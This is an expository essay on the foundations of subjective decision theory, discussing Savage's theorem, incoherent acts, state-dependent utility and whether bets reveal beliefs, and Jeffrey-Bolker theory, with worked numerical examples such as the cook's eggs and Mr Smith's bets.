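Savage preferred to infer people's beliefs from their choices rather than ask them. In his example, someone is about to open a brown egg and a white egg. We let them choose one egg and pay them a dollar if it is good. Whichever they choose, we also exchange both eggs for two that are guaranteed to be good. If they choose the brown egg, we conclude that they think it is at least as likely to be good as the white one.

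The exchange of eggs matters because a dollar might be worth more to someone who has just lost their breakfast. With the exchange, the person ends up with two good eggs in every state, and the only difference is whether they also have the dollar.

The same method gives credences numerical values if the agent can compare them with something suitable, like the wheel in the earlier example. The wheel needed stated odds, but a coin that the agent is convinced is fair would work instead. Ten tosses give 1,024 equally likely sequences of heads and tails, and more tosses give finer divisions. Savage didn't assume that such a coin exists, because his axiom about dividing the states already allows divisions as fine as the method needs.

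Once events have numerical credences, an act that gives the best outcome if some event happens and the worst otherwise works like a lottery with known odds. Savage could then find the utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

### Acts that nobody can perform

The theory so far has assumed that the agent can attach any prize to any event and has preferences among outcomes. Savage started only with preferences among acts. He connected these to preferences among outcomes with constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Preferring a six-egg omelette to a five-egg omelette means preferring the constant act that gives the six-egg omelette to the one that gives the five-egg omelette. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) notes that Savage's proof strategy is feasible only if the agent ranks every act with a finite number of outcomes.

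One of the cook's 36 acts must therefore produce a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Perhaps a neighbour could supply another egg, but it is harder to see how the cook could get "five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed" when the sixth egg is rotten, because the other five eggs are all in the omelette. In the original table, three of the six outcomes occur only if the egg is good, and the other three only if it is rotten. So only 3 × 3 = 9 of the 36 acts give an outcome that the table allows in each state, and none of the nine is constant.

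Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, point out that Savage's proof needs every outcome to have a constant act, an assumption he never stated. They accept that the cook can imagine a miracle that makes a six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one, but the cook also has to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it against ordinary possibilities. In another of their examples, a traveller's flight may be cancelled. "Arrived by plane" can't be the outcome if there was no flight, yet the traveller has to compare acts that have that outcome even then. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent who has to rank an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip.

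The economist Robert Aumann complained about this in a letter to Savage in January 1971. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) quotes his example of a nonsensical act: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." Savage replied later that month that he found such acts fanciful but not nonsensical, and was "prepared to live with them until something better comes along". He said he could even contemplate a lady dying medically and yet being restored to her husband in good health.

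Savage's theory places conflicting requirements on outcomes. The tennis racket example shows that they have to be detailed, or the preference order over them will depend on the state. But constant acts require each outcome to be possible in every state, and the more detail an outcome includes, the fewer states it can occur in. "Sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket" can't happen if the picnic is in a forest. Complete histories are the extreme case. A history in which the sixth egg is good can't occur in a state where the egg is rotten, so a constant act that always gives that history is a contradiction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows complete histories as outcomes, but Savage's does not, unless the modeller removes from each history everything that the state already settles.

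### States as lists of results

Schipper makes the problem precise by building the states from the actions and their possible results. Each state is a list of what every action would lead to. In his example, someone can own a firm or not, and each action leads to either $100 or $0. There are four possible lists:

| Action | Both pay | Only owning pays | Only not owning pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
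| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own the firm | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

Savage's theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning $100 or $0 to the four states, which makes 2⁴ = 16 acts. Some of these make no sense. An act that gives $0 when both actions pay is one, because nothing the person can do leads to $0 in that state, and an act that gives $100 when neither action pays is another. What Schipper calls a coherent act must give $100 in the first column, $0 in the last, and either amount in the two middle columns. This leaves four acts. Two are the original actions, owning the firm and not owning it. The third is a contract under which the person owns the firm exactly when owning pays. The fourth is a contract that gives $0 whenever either action would.

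Both constant acts are incoherent, because a certain $100 is impossible when neither action pays and a certain $0 is impossible when both do. Adding an action that pays $100 in the last column would not make the certain $100 coherent, because the new list of states would include one in which the new action doesn't pay either. The proportion of coherent acts falls quickly as the number of outcomes grows. With two actions and three outcomes, there are 9 states and 3⁹ = 19,683 acts, of which 64 are coherent.

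Decision theorists usually avoid the issue by labelling states, for example by the colours of balls in an urn, without listing what each action would lead to. The set of acts still includes the incoherent ones, but the labels make them hard to notice.

### One more ball in the urn

Schipper also shows that leaving out states can change whether someone's choices appear to violate the axioms. His example is a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Someone will draw one ball from an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Schipper added the "extra" column in the table.

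| Bet | Red | Green | Blue | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B, because they know how many balls are red, and D to C, because they know that 60 balls are green or blue. If the states are only the three colours, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. A and B both give $0 if the ball is blue, and changing that $0 to $100 turns A into C and B into D. The principle therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. Choosing A over B implies a higher credence in red than in green, while choosing D over C implies the opposite.

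But a participant may not entirely believe the experimenter's description of the bets. With four bets and two possible payoffs, there are 2⁴ = 16 lists of results, and the three colours account for only three of them. Suppose the participant thinks the urn holds 30 balls of each colour and one brown ball, and that A and D pay $100 if it comes up but B and C pay nothing. The average payoffs are then:

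- A: 31/91 × $100, or about $34
- B: 30/91 × $100, or about $33
- C: 60/91 × $100, or about $66
- D: 61/91 × $100, or about $67

The participant prefers A to B and D to C while maximising expected utility. These preferences don't violate the sure-thing principle, because the extra column means that A and C no longer differ only in their results for blue.

This is a good argument against inferring a violation directly from someone's choices, but it's a weak explanation of why people make those choices. They would have to suspect a brown ball that pays out on A and D, since one that paid out on B and C would have the opposite effect. One brown ball also makes A worth only about $1.10 more than B, so someone who cares only about average payoffs and would pay $10 to have A instead of B must think there are as many as ten brown balls in the urn.

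### Three remedies

Schipper considers three ways of dealing with incoherent acts, and thinks each limits what choices can reveal about an agent's beliefs.

One remedy is to keep only the states in which every outcome results from some action. In the firm example, this removes the first and last columns. Every act on the remaining two states is coherent, including the constant ones. But the theory now treats the removed states as having probability zero, although nothing in the agent's behaviour shows this. The model can't represent the belief of a person who fears that the firm is worthless and that there is nothing better to do with the money.

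Another remedy is to keep all the states and remove the incoherent acts. Choices among the four remaining acts have a clear meaning, and they allow six pairwise comparisons. But these choices reveal much less than choices among all sixteen acts would. The four acts all give the same result as each other in the state where both actions pay, and also in the state where neither does, so no choice among them can show how likely the agent thinks those states are.

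For an agent that maximises expected utility, this gap makes no difference to what it chooses. It can matter under other theories. In maxmin expected utility, for instance, an agent has several probability functions and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. Schipper's example has two acts, a and b, whose payoffs we can treat as utilities:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
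|---|---|---|---|
| a | 132 | 0 | −36 |
| b | 36 | 60 | −36 |
| Probability function p | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability function q | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Under p, act a is worth 32 and act b is worth 20. Under q, they are worth 24 and 30. The lowest values are 24 for a and 20 for b, so the agent chooses a. Both acts give −36 in state 3, yet removing that state changes the choice. If we keep the relative probabilities of the other two states, a is worth 66 under p and 44 under q, while b is worth 48 and 52. The lowest values are now 44 for a and 48 for b, so the agent chooses b.

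The last remedy is to accept incoherent acts, as Savage did. Schipper compares them to badly written contracts. People sign contracts that contradict themselves, and courts have to decide what follows. But it's hard to see how an experimenter could offer someone a real choice between incoherent acts, or what we should conclude from the choice. Schipper observes that 45 years after the exchange of letters, no better solution seems to have appeared.

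### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage's advice about the tennis racket was to describe outcomes more fully, but he doubted that anyone could describe them completely. In his example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The convertible is worth more if Jones manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm, and the money is worth more if someone in his family falls ill. So from a wider point of view, having the convertible is an act with an uncertain outcome, though it is natural to treat all three options as certain outcomes.

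Savage called the simplified problem a small world and the full problem the grand world. A state of the small world is an event in the grand world. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state if the world is that one egg, but a set of 2¹¹ = 2,048 states if the world is a dozen eggs. An outcome in the small world is an act in the grand world. Savage suspected that true outcomes, with no uncertainty left in them, are an idealisation that we may never come close to.

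Savage could give no general rules for choosing a small world, and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's followers have ignored the restriction to small worlds and treat his theory as the rational way to decide in all circumstances.

The choice of small world can affect the credences as well as the utilities. Suppose Jones has credence 0.4 that the summer will be hot and 0.6 that it will be cool, and his utilities in the finer model are:

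| Prize | Hot summer | Cool summer |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 10 | 5 |
| Sedan | 8 | 4 |
| No car | 0 | 0 |

A dealer offers Jones a choice between a free convertible if the summer is hot and a free one if it is cool. The first offer is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to him and the second is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, so he chooses the first. A modeller who treats "convertible" as an outcome with one fixed utility will wrongly conclude that Jones thinks a hot summer is more likely. Changing the prize to a sedan doesn't reveal the mistake, because the offers are then worth 3.2 and 2.4 and Jones still chooses the first.

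A model with fixed utilities of 10, 8 and 0, and a credence of 4/7 (about 0.57) in a hot summer, ranks every act involving these three prizes exactly as Jones does. His preferences among these acts also satisfy both of the axioms meant to separate tastes from beliefs. The model's credence is still wrong, because the value of a car depends on the weather. Adding a sum of money worth 3 to Jones in any weather would expose the mistake. He would rather receive the money if the summer is cool than if it is hot (an expected utility of 1.8 against 1.2), which violates the requirement that the choice of event must not depend on the prize. Whether a modeller notices the mistake therefore depends on which prizes the small world includes.

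### Doing without most constant acts

Gaifman and Liu show that Savage needs far fewer impossible acts than he assumed. They require only two constant acts that the agent doesn't regard as equally good, rather than a constant act for every outcome. For the cook, these could be receiving $20 and receiving nothing, in each case whatever the egg is like.

We can find the cook's credences by asking which events the cook would rather have the $20 depend on. To find the utility of a six-egg omelette, we offer the omelette if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten, so the cook never has to consider a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. We compare this with an offer of $20 if the egg is good and a spinning wheel also stops in a marked section, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the cook is indifferent when the marked section covers 60% of the wheel. If the cook's credence that the egg is good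 is 0.9, the second offer gives a 0.54 chance of the $20. Dividing this by 0.9 gives the omelette a utility of 0.6, on a scale where nothing is 0 and $20 is 1.

This method works for any outcome that some act can produce in an event the agent considers possible. Gaifman and Liu first presented it in *Context-dependent Utilities*. In the later paper they also relax a technical requirement on events, so their theorem requires only as many states as there are whole numbers, while Savage's requires at least as many as there are real numbers.

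Gaifman and Liu's result covers only acts with a finite number of possible outcomes. They think this is enough for any decision that a person could face. Savage had considered that argument and rejected it, because it would also make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics, where they are plainly useful. Gaifman and Liu answer that his theory is meant to be a philosophical foundation for probability, and that mathematical convenience is a poor reason to require that agents can evaluate miracles. Their answer seems right for the omelette. But their method still relies on two prizes, each worth the same to the agent in every state, so it doesn't solve Jones's problem with the weather.

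### Programs instead of acts

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) change the inputs more radically, by giving the agent preferences over simple computer programs. Their reason is that real options don't come with a list of states and outcomes. People choose between things like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank", and work out for themselves what might happen.

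A program can combine basic choices and yes-or-no tests, each drawn from a finite list, using "if … then … else", as in "if the broker recommends IBM, then buy IBM, else buy Google". If the agent's preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, one can construct a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability function and a utility function that together represent those preferences. Each test becomes an event, and each program becomes a function from states to outcomes. The axioms don't require the agent to be able to rank every pair of programs. An agent that can't may need several probability functions or several utility functions to represent its preferences.

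Programs only recombine choices the agent already has, so the theory doesn't need an act that miraculously produces an omelette. The cook's three basic choices and one test, "the egg is rotten", produce nine different functions, the same nine acts counted earlier. The cook still can't carry out some of these in practice. For example, "If the egg is rotten, then throw it away, else break it into the bowl" is a valid program, but the cook can't run it without a way to check an unopened egg.

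Using programs also allows the theory to represent people whose choices depend on how someone describes the options. In an experiment from 1982, researchers asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. They told one group how many patients out of 100 would survive:

| Treatment | Alive after treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
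| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Only 18% of this group preferred radiation. Another group received the same figures stated as deaths, such as 10 deaths from surgery instead of 90 survivors, and 44% preferred radiation. In Savage's framework, "90 live" and "10 die" are the same event, so a single person who chose differently in the two cases would have inconsistent preferences. Blume and colleagues treat them as two separate tests, which the agent may not realise are equivalent. A modeller can represent a more careful agent by assuming that the agent takes the equivalence for granted.

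Blume and colleagues see it as an advantage that a modeller could, in principle, check whether someone maximises expected utility without knowing the person's states or outcomes. But passing this check shows only that some set of outcomes fits the person's choices, not whether those outcomes are sums of money, snapshots of the world or complete histories. They also prove a version of their theorem in which the outcomes are fixed in advance, and there the states have to contain more information than the answers to the tests.

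## Utility that depends on the state, and credences that cannot be recovered

In the example of Jones and the car dealer, a sum of money exposed the modeller's mistake because it was worth the same to Jones in any weather. Sometimes no prize is worth the same in every state. In the 1971 letter to Savage in which he objected to sunshine in the rain, Aumann also described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. If she dies, money will be worth less to him, so he would rather win $100 if she lives than if she dies, even if he thinks the two equally likely. The economist Jacques Drèze published the exchange in 1987, with Aumann's letter titled *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*.

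### What the husband's bets show

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) calls the man Mr Smith and suggests that he might be a surgeon, which would give his wife a reason to want his opinion before she agrees to the operation. A decision theorist tries to learn his opinion by offering him bets. If his wife lives, each dollar has a utility of 1 to him. If she dies, the value of money depends on how he reacts, and Baccelli considers four possible reactions.

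| Husband | Utility of $x if she dies | His credence that she lives | What his bets seem to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | nothing consistent |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | she is certain to live |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | she has a 2/3 chance of living |

The cautious husband would take fewer risks without his wife's support, so $x has utility x for him if she lives and √x if she dies. Suppose he can bet either that she dies, or that she lives and a wheel stops on a section covering a fifth of its rim. His credences in these events are 0.5 and 0.1. If the prize is $100, he chooses the bet with the wheel, because its expected utility is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and that of the bet on her death is 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, he chooses the bet on her death, because its expected utility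 is 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and that of the bet with the wheel is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. This violates Savage's requirement that the choice of event not depend on the prize.

If his wife died, the ascetic husband would give up worldly things, and money would be a burden to him. He still prefers $1 for certain to nothing, because its expected utility is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But a bet that pays $1 if she dies has an expected utility of −1/3, so he would rather have a bet that pays $1 if something impossible happens, which has an expected utility of 0. His ranking of $1 and nothing depends on whether she dies, which violates another of Savage's axioms.

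Savage's theorem doesn't apply to either of these men, so it doesn't give a wrong answer about them. The other two satisfy every axiom. The devastated husband would have no use for money if his wife died, so he gives nothing for a bet on her death, and the theorem assigns her death a probability of zero. She would conclude that her husband, an expert, considers the operation perfectly safe, when he gives her an even chance. For the downhearted husband, $1 if his wife lives is worth 1/2 and $1 if she dies is worth 1/4. The theorem treats the whole difference as a difference in belief, which gives her a 2/3 chance of living.

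The husband's bets are distorted because his wife's death would change how much difference money makes to him. Grief alone would not distort them, because if we subtracted a million from the utility of every outcome in which she dies, the expected utility of each bet would fall by the same amount and he would still make the same bets.

### Savage's answer

Savage replied, much as he had about the tennis racket, that the example misdescribes the outcomes. Mr Smith's outcomes are "$100 and my wife is alive" and "$100 and my wife is dead", not just sums of money. These two outcomes can have different utilities without any outcome's utility depending on the state.

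This is a sensible account of what Mr Smith cares about, but it doesn't make his credence easier to find. To derive his credence from the theorem, we need his preferences about impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. If we leave these acts out, we have only the original bets with longer descriptions, which are no more informative.

Baccelli also objects that the answer rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Savage's axioms are conditions that an agent's preferences might fail to meet. If every outcome includes the state in which it occurs, nobody can violate the axioms about tastes and beliefs in the way the cautious and ascetic husbands do. Yet economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

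### Horse races and roulette wheels

Aumann had helped prove a theorem with the same weakness. In *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), he and the statistician Frank Anscombe combined Savage's states with von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. An act in their theorem assigns each state a lottery rather than a single prize. The agent bets on a horse race, which has no stated odds, and the prize is a spin of a roulette wheel, whose odds everyone knows. For the cook, one act might give a 50% chance of $20 if the egg is good and a cup of coffee for certain if it is rotten. Because the wheel can be divided as finely as needed, the theorem works with finitely many states, even just the egg's two.

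Part of the proof applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to these acts. As HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains, each state at first gets its own utility function. The value of an act is the sum, over all the states, of the expected value of the lottery it gives there. For the cook, the numbers might be:

| Prize | Value if the egg is good | Value if the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
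| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| $20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Nothing so far separates the cook's beliefs from the cook's tastes. The $20 may count for more in the first column because the cook thinks the egg is probably good, or because money is more useful to someone who has a good egg.

The monotonicity axiom introduces state-independence. It compares the lotteries that two acts give in each state as if the agent would receive them whatever happened. If the agent likes the first act's lottery at least as much in every state, it must like the first act at least as much overall. The agent therefore ranks lotteries in the same order in every state that matters to its choices. That order fixes utility except for its zero point and unit, so once both columns of the table start at zero, one must be a multiple of the other, in this case nine times as large. Anscombe and Aumann attribute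 the factor of nine to belief, which gives credences of 0.9 and 0.1 and a single utility function with values 0, 0.6 and 1.

Monotonicity excludes the ascetic and the cautious husband. The cautious husband prefers a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $40 if his wife lives (expected utility 50 against 40) but not if she dies (5 against about 6.3). The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy monotonicity, so the axiom is weaker than the assumption that a prize actually has the same utility in every state. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) makes this distinction. Choices can test whether some state-independent utility function fits an agent's preferences, but not whether that function is the agent's actual one.

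### Why no choice can settle it

Let p(s) be the credence a theorem assigns to state s, and u(x) the utility it assigns to outcome x. Choose any other probability function q that is above zero wherever p is, and define a new, state-dependent utility:

v(s, x) = p(s)u(x)/q(s)

Then q(s)v(s, x) = p(s)u(x) for every state s and outcome x. An act's expected utility is a sum of these products, so each act has the same expected utility under q and v as under p and u.

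To replace the cook's credence of 0.9 in a good egg with 0.5, we multiply the utilities in the good state by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and those in the rotten state by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Act | New utility if good | New utility if rotten | Expected utility at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 18 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Break into saucer | 16.2 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| Throw away | 10.8 | 1.6 | 6.2 |

The last column matches the original calculation. In this table, each of the six outcomes occurs in only one state, so the new numbers form an ordinary utility function over outcomes. The dependence on the state appears only if we consider acts like the one that produces a six-egg omelette from a rotten egg. That omelette would be worth 2, whereas one made from good eggs is worth 18. Savage's theorem gives 0.9 rather than 0.5 because it requires the two omelettes to have the same utility.

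New evidence doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either. Suppose the cook notices a faint smell that is four times as likely to come from a rotten egg as from a good one. By the usual updating rule, a credence of 0.9 in a good egg falls to 9/13, or about 0.69, and a credence of 0.5 falls to 0.2. With the matching utilities, both descriptions now rank the saucer first, the bowl second and the bin last.

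The probability function in Savage's theorem is therefore unique only among descriptions in which utility doesn't depend on the state. Baccelli finds that without that restriction, all we can safely conclude about an agent's beliefs is that if it cares which prize it gets when an event happens, it gives that event a credence above zero. We can't even conclude that it thinks one event is more likely than another.

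The same ambiguity appears in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), where utility can depend on what would have happened under other decisions. Any two pairs of utility and probability with the same product fit the same preferences when the agent compares decisions within each state. Even if the state is known, adding the same amount to the utility of every decision in that state, like the million subtracted from the husband's utilities, doesn't change these comparisons.

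### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the problem arises even when only money is at stake. The same preferences can yield different credences depending on whether we treat dollars or yen as having constant value across states.

Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and someone is indifferent between winning $1 if the rate is 100 and winning $1 if it is 200. Assume also that, for small sums, twice as much money is worth twice as much to this person. If a dollar has the same utility for them in both states, their credence in each rate must be 1/2.

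Now we offer prizes in yen. At the 100 rate, 100 yen is worth a dollar, and at the 200 rate it is worth 50 cents. This person is therefore indifferent between winning 100 yen at the 100 rate and winning 200 yen at the 200 rate. If a yen has the same utility in both states, the person must think the 100 rate is twice as likely as the 200 rate, with credences of 2/3 and 1/3.

The dollar and yen descriptions rank every bet the same way. Suppose one bet pays 200 yen if the exchange rate is 100 yen to the dollar, and another pays 300 yen if the rate is 200. In dollars, the prizes are worth $2 and $1.50, and each rate has probability 1/2, so the expected values are $1 and $0.75. In yen, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so the expected values are 2/3 × 200 ≈ 133 and 1/3 × 300 = 100, and the person still takes the first bet.

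The preferences satisfy the Anscombe–Aumann axioms whether the prizes are in dollars or yen. So the axioms don't determine which currency has the same value in every state, and perhaps neither does. Dollars might have constant utility for someone who shops in New York, but not if the exchange rate affects prices there. For any credence between 0 and 1, we could invent a currency that yields that credence if we assume the currency's value is constant. Probabilities inferred from market prices have a similar ambiguity.

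### Looking for more evidence

Drèze and the economist Edi Karni consider agents who can influence which state occurs. One of Drèze's examples is an archer who bets on his own shots. If he gets $100 for missing, he may miss on purpose, so his bets aren't a straightforward guide to his confidence. Economists call this moral hazard. But his influence also allows a comparison that ordinary bets don't.

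Suppose the shooter can hit or miss an easy target at will. He is indifferent between hitting it for nothing and missing it for $40, and between hitting it for $50 and missing it for $140. An extra $50 when he hits is then worth as much to him as an extra $100 when he misses. If the same is true of harder shots, an observer can allow for the difference when interpreting his bets on them.

Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, find that choices in their model identify the utilities to the same extent as the probabilities, though that extent may be limited. The archer's control over his arrow doesn't help us compare the value of money to him on a wet day and a dry one, so his credence about rain remains unknown. Nor does the method help with Mr Smith, who has no influence over the operation. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and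 State-Dependent Utility*, argues that even when an agent can influence the result, an observer who sees only its bets, and not the actions it takes to affect the result, generally can't identify its beliefs. Karni's approach assumes that the observer can see those actions.

Karni and David Schmeidler proposed another method, asking about hypothetical situations with stated probabilities. We ask the downhearted husband to imagine that his wife has an even chance of surviving. He is then indifferent between an extra $100 if she lives and an extra $200 if she dies, so a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives. He is also indifferent between a real bet that pays $100 if she lives and one that pays $200 if she dies. Since the real bets balance at the same amounts as the imagined ones, his own credence that she will live must be 1/2.

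This method can also distinguish two reasons for ignoring a bet. If the devastated husband says money would mean nothing to him after his wife's death, we know his lack of interest in bets on her death comes from his tastes. We still can't find his credence, but we no longer mistake it for zero. If he says he would value the money, and his real and hypothetical preferences otherwise agree, his lack of interest shows that he thinks she can't die.

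Nobody can make some of the choices involved. Mr Smith has to compare outcomes such as "$100 and she has lived" and "$0 and she has died", or lotteries that give her different chances of survival. Each option is possible on its own, unlike Savage's miraculous acts, and he can say which he prefers, but no experimenter can offer him the choice. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences of this kind, at least for agents that can't influence the events. This requirement conflicts with a common principle in economics, that statements about preference should be statements about choice.

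Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, tries to stay closer to ordinary bets by introducing a proxy, a further fact that the agent doesn't care about once the state is settled. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two equally paid surgeons, A or B, will operate on Mrs Smith, and her husband cares only whether she lives. We offer him some bets about who operated that count only if she lives, and others that count only if she dies. Within each set of bets, money has the same value to him whoever operated, so the bets can reveal his credences about the surgeon given that she lives and given that she dies.

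Suppose his credence that it was A is 5/8 if she lives and 1/4 if she dies. If p is his credence that she lives, his overall credence in A is 5/8 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p). This must equal 1/2 because of the coin, so p = 2/3.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023) compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers study a relationship indirectly through a third quantity. The method depends heavily on finding a suitable proxy. In the surgeon example, we must assume that Mr Smith believes the coin is fair and has no grudge against either surgeon. The example also fails for the devastated husband, who won't care about any bet that pays only if his wife is dead.

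A simpler alternative is to ask people which events they think more likely. Economists have mostly preferred bets because they want the beliefs that people act on, and people lose nothing by answering a question falsely. But Mr Smith has good reason to answer his wife honestly, and his answer would be much better evidence of what he believes than his bets would.

### Whether a convenient description is enough

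Some decision theorists think that if the aim is to predict what the cook will do, we may as well use the simpler description, because credence 0.9 with one set of utilities works exactly as well as credence 0.5 with the other. Others go further and keep only the products of credence and utility. Baccelli accepts that these products predict much of the behaviour that interests economists, but notes that the choice of description can matter in some strategic situations that unfold over time.

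In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that many probability functions can fit the same preferences when utility depends on the event. They give a reason from economic theory for choosing one of them as the agent's subjective probabilities. That choice may be useful to an economist, but its usefulness is not evidence that the chosen function represents the agent's beliefs.

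The defenders of convenience are therefore largely right about prediction. Their case is weaker when someone wants to use the credence apart from the utilities. Mrs Smith wants to know her chances of survival, and she can't learn them from even a perfect forecast of her husband's bets. People also need the credence itself when they combine the opinions of several experts, or apply one of the many economic theorems that assume people start with the same beliefs. If another surgeon, who has never met Mrs Smith, also gives her an even chance, that surgeon's bets would indicate a probability of 1/2 while the devastated husband's would indicate certainty. The two would appear to disagree about the operation even though they have the same opinion of it.

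## Jeffrey and Bolker: one set of propositions for both utility and credence

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts by applying both credence and utility to propositions and treating an act as a proposition that the agent can choose to make true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory, published in 1966 and 1967.

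A proposition is anything that can be true or false, like "the sixth egg is rotten" or "the cook breaks the egg into the bowl". We can think of it as the set of complete histories (philosophers call them possible worlds) in which it is true. Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its desirability, which measures how much the agent would welcome the news that the proposition is true. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* states his rule for choice as choosing the act with the highest news value.

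### The averaging rule

If A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their credences:

U(A or B) = (P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that beliefs therefore affect utilities. If an agent prefers A to B and learns something that makes A more likely than B, the utility of "A or B" goes up.

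"The cook breaks the egg into the bowl" can be true with a good egg, worth 10, or a rotten one, worth 0. If the cook has credence 0.9 that the egg is good, the act has utility 9.0. This matches the earlier answer because choosing the bowl tells the cook nothing about the egg.

But "the egg is rotten" now has a utility as well, which it didn't have in Savage's framework. To calculate it, we need to know how likely the cook thinks each act is. Suppose the cook has credence 0.5 in using the bowl, 0.25 in using the saucer and 0.25 in throwing the egg away. Then:

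- The egg is good: 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 6 = 8.75
- The egg is rotten: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.75

Even "the cook gets a six-egg omelette" has a utility that depends on credences. The omelette can come with a clean saucer, worth 10, or with a saucer to wash, worth 9. The cook thinks a clean saucer is twice as likely as one to wash, so the omelette is worth about 9.67. If the cook came to think a saucer to wash was more likely, the omelette would be worth slightly less.

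John Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990) illustrates the general point with one of Savage's own examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The value of the swim depends on the chance of getting cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning. Bolker's theorem assumes that any proposition in the set can be divided again and again into more specific ones, a property called atomlessness. The set therefore can't include a proposition that is true in only one complete history, so complete histories can't be outcomes here as they can in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

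Broome uses this feature to argue against a proposal in welfare economics. If people disagree about the risks of a policy, a government might want to respect their wishes without adopting their beliefs, by combining their preferences about outcomes with its own probabilities. That requires outcomes whose value to a person doesn't depend on that person's beliefs, and Jeffrey's theory has none. Broome considers this objection strong but not conclusive, because complete possible worlds might still serve as the outcomes.

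Joining propositions with "or" also differs from setting up a gamble. A gamble might give fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin can affect the weather, so someone who ranks this gamble has to imagine that it could. Joining propositions with "or" doesn't require imagining any new causal connection, and it leaves their credences relative to each other unchanged. Jeffrey thought this was the main advantage of his theory.

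### Bolker's axioms

The agent must have a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of all the propositions in the set, except the contradictory one. Nobody has preferences about so many propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that the agent could fill any gaps in its ranking without violating the other requirements. The philosopher James Joyce defends atomlessness in the same way in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999).

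The averaging axiom says that if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B". This resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, but Broome notes that it is much weaker. Independence applies to mixtures with any probabilities, whereas averaging applies only to mixtures weighted in proportion to the agent's own credences in A and B.

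Averaging also rules out propositions with zero credence. If B were worse than A but had zero credence, "A or B" would be exactly as good as A, but the axiom says it must be worse. Bolker therefore left such propositions out of the set. For example, a cook who is certain that a six-egg omelette can't be made from five good eggs and a rotten one doesn't have to say how good that omelette would be.

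The impartiality axiom provides a test of whether two propositions are equally likely. Suppose A and B are each worth 5, and C, which is incompatible with both, is worth 10 and has credence 0.2. If A and B each have credence 0.3, then "A or C" and "B or C" are both worth 7. If A has credence 0.6 and B has 0.2, then "A or C" is worth 6.25 and "B or C" is worth 7.5. Indifference between "A or C" and "B or C" shows that A and B are equally likely. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every C that is incompatible with both A and B and not exactly as good as they are.

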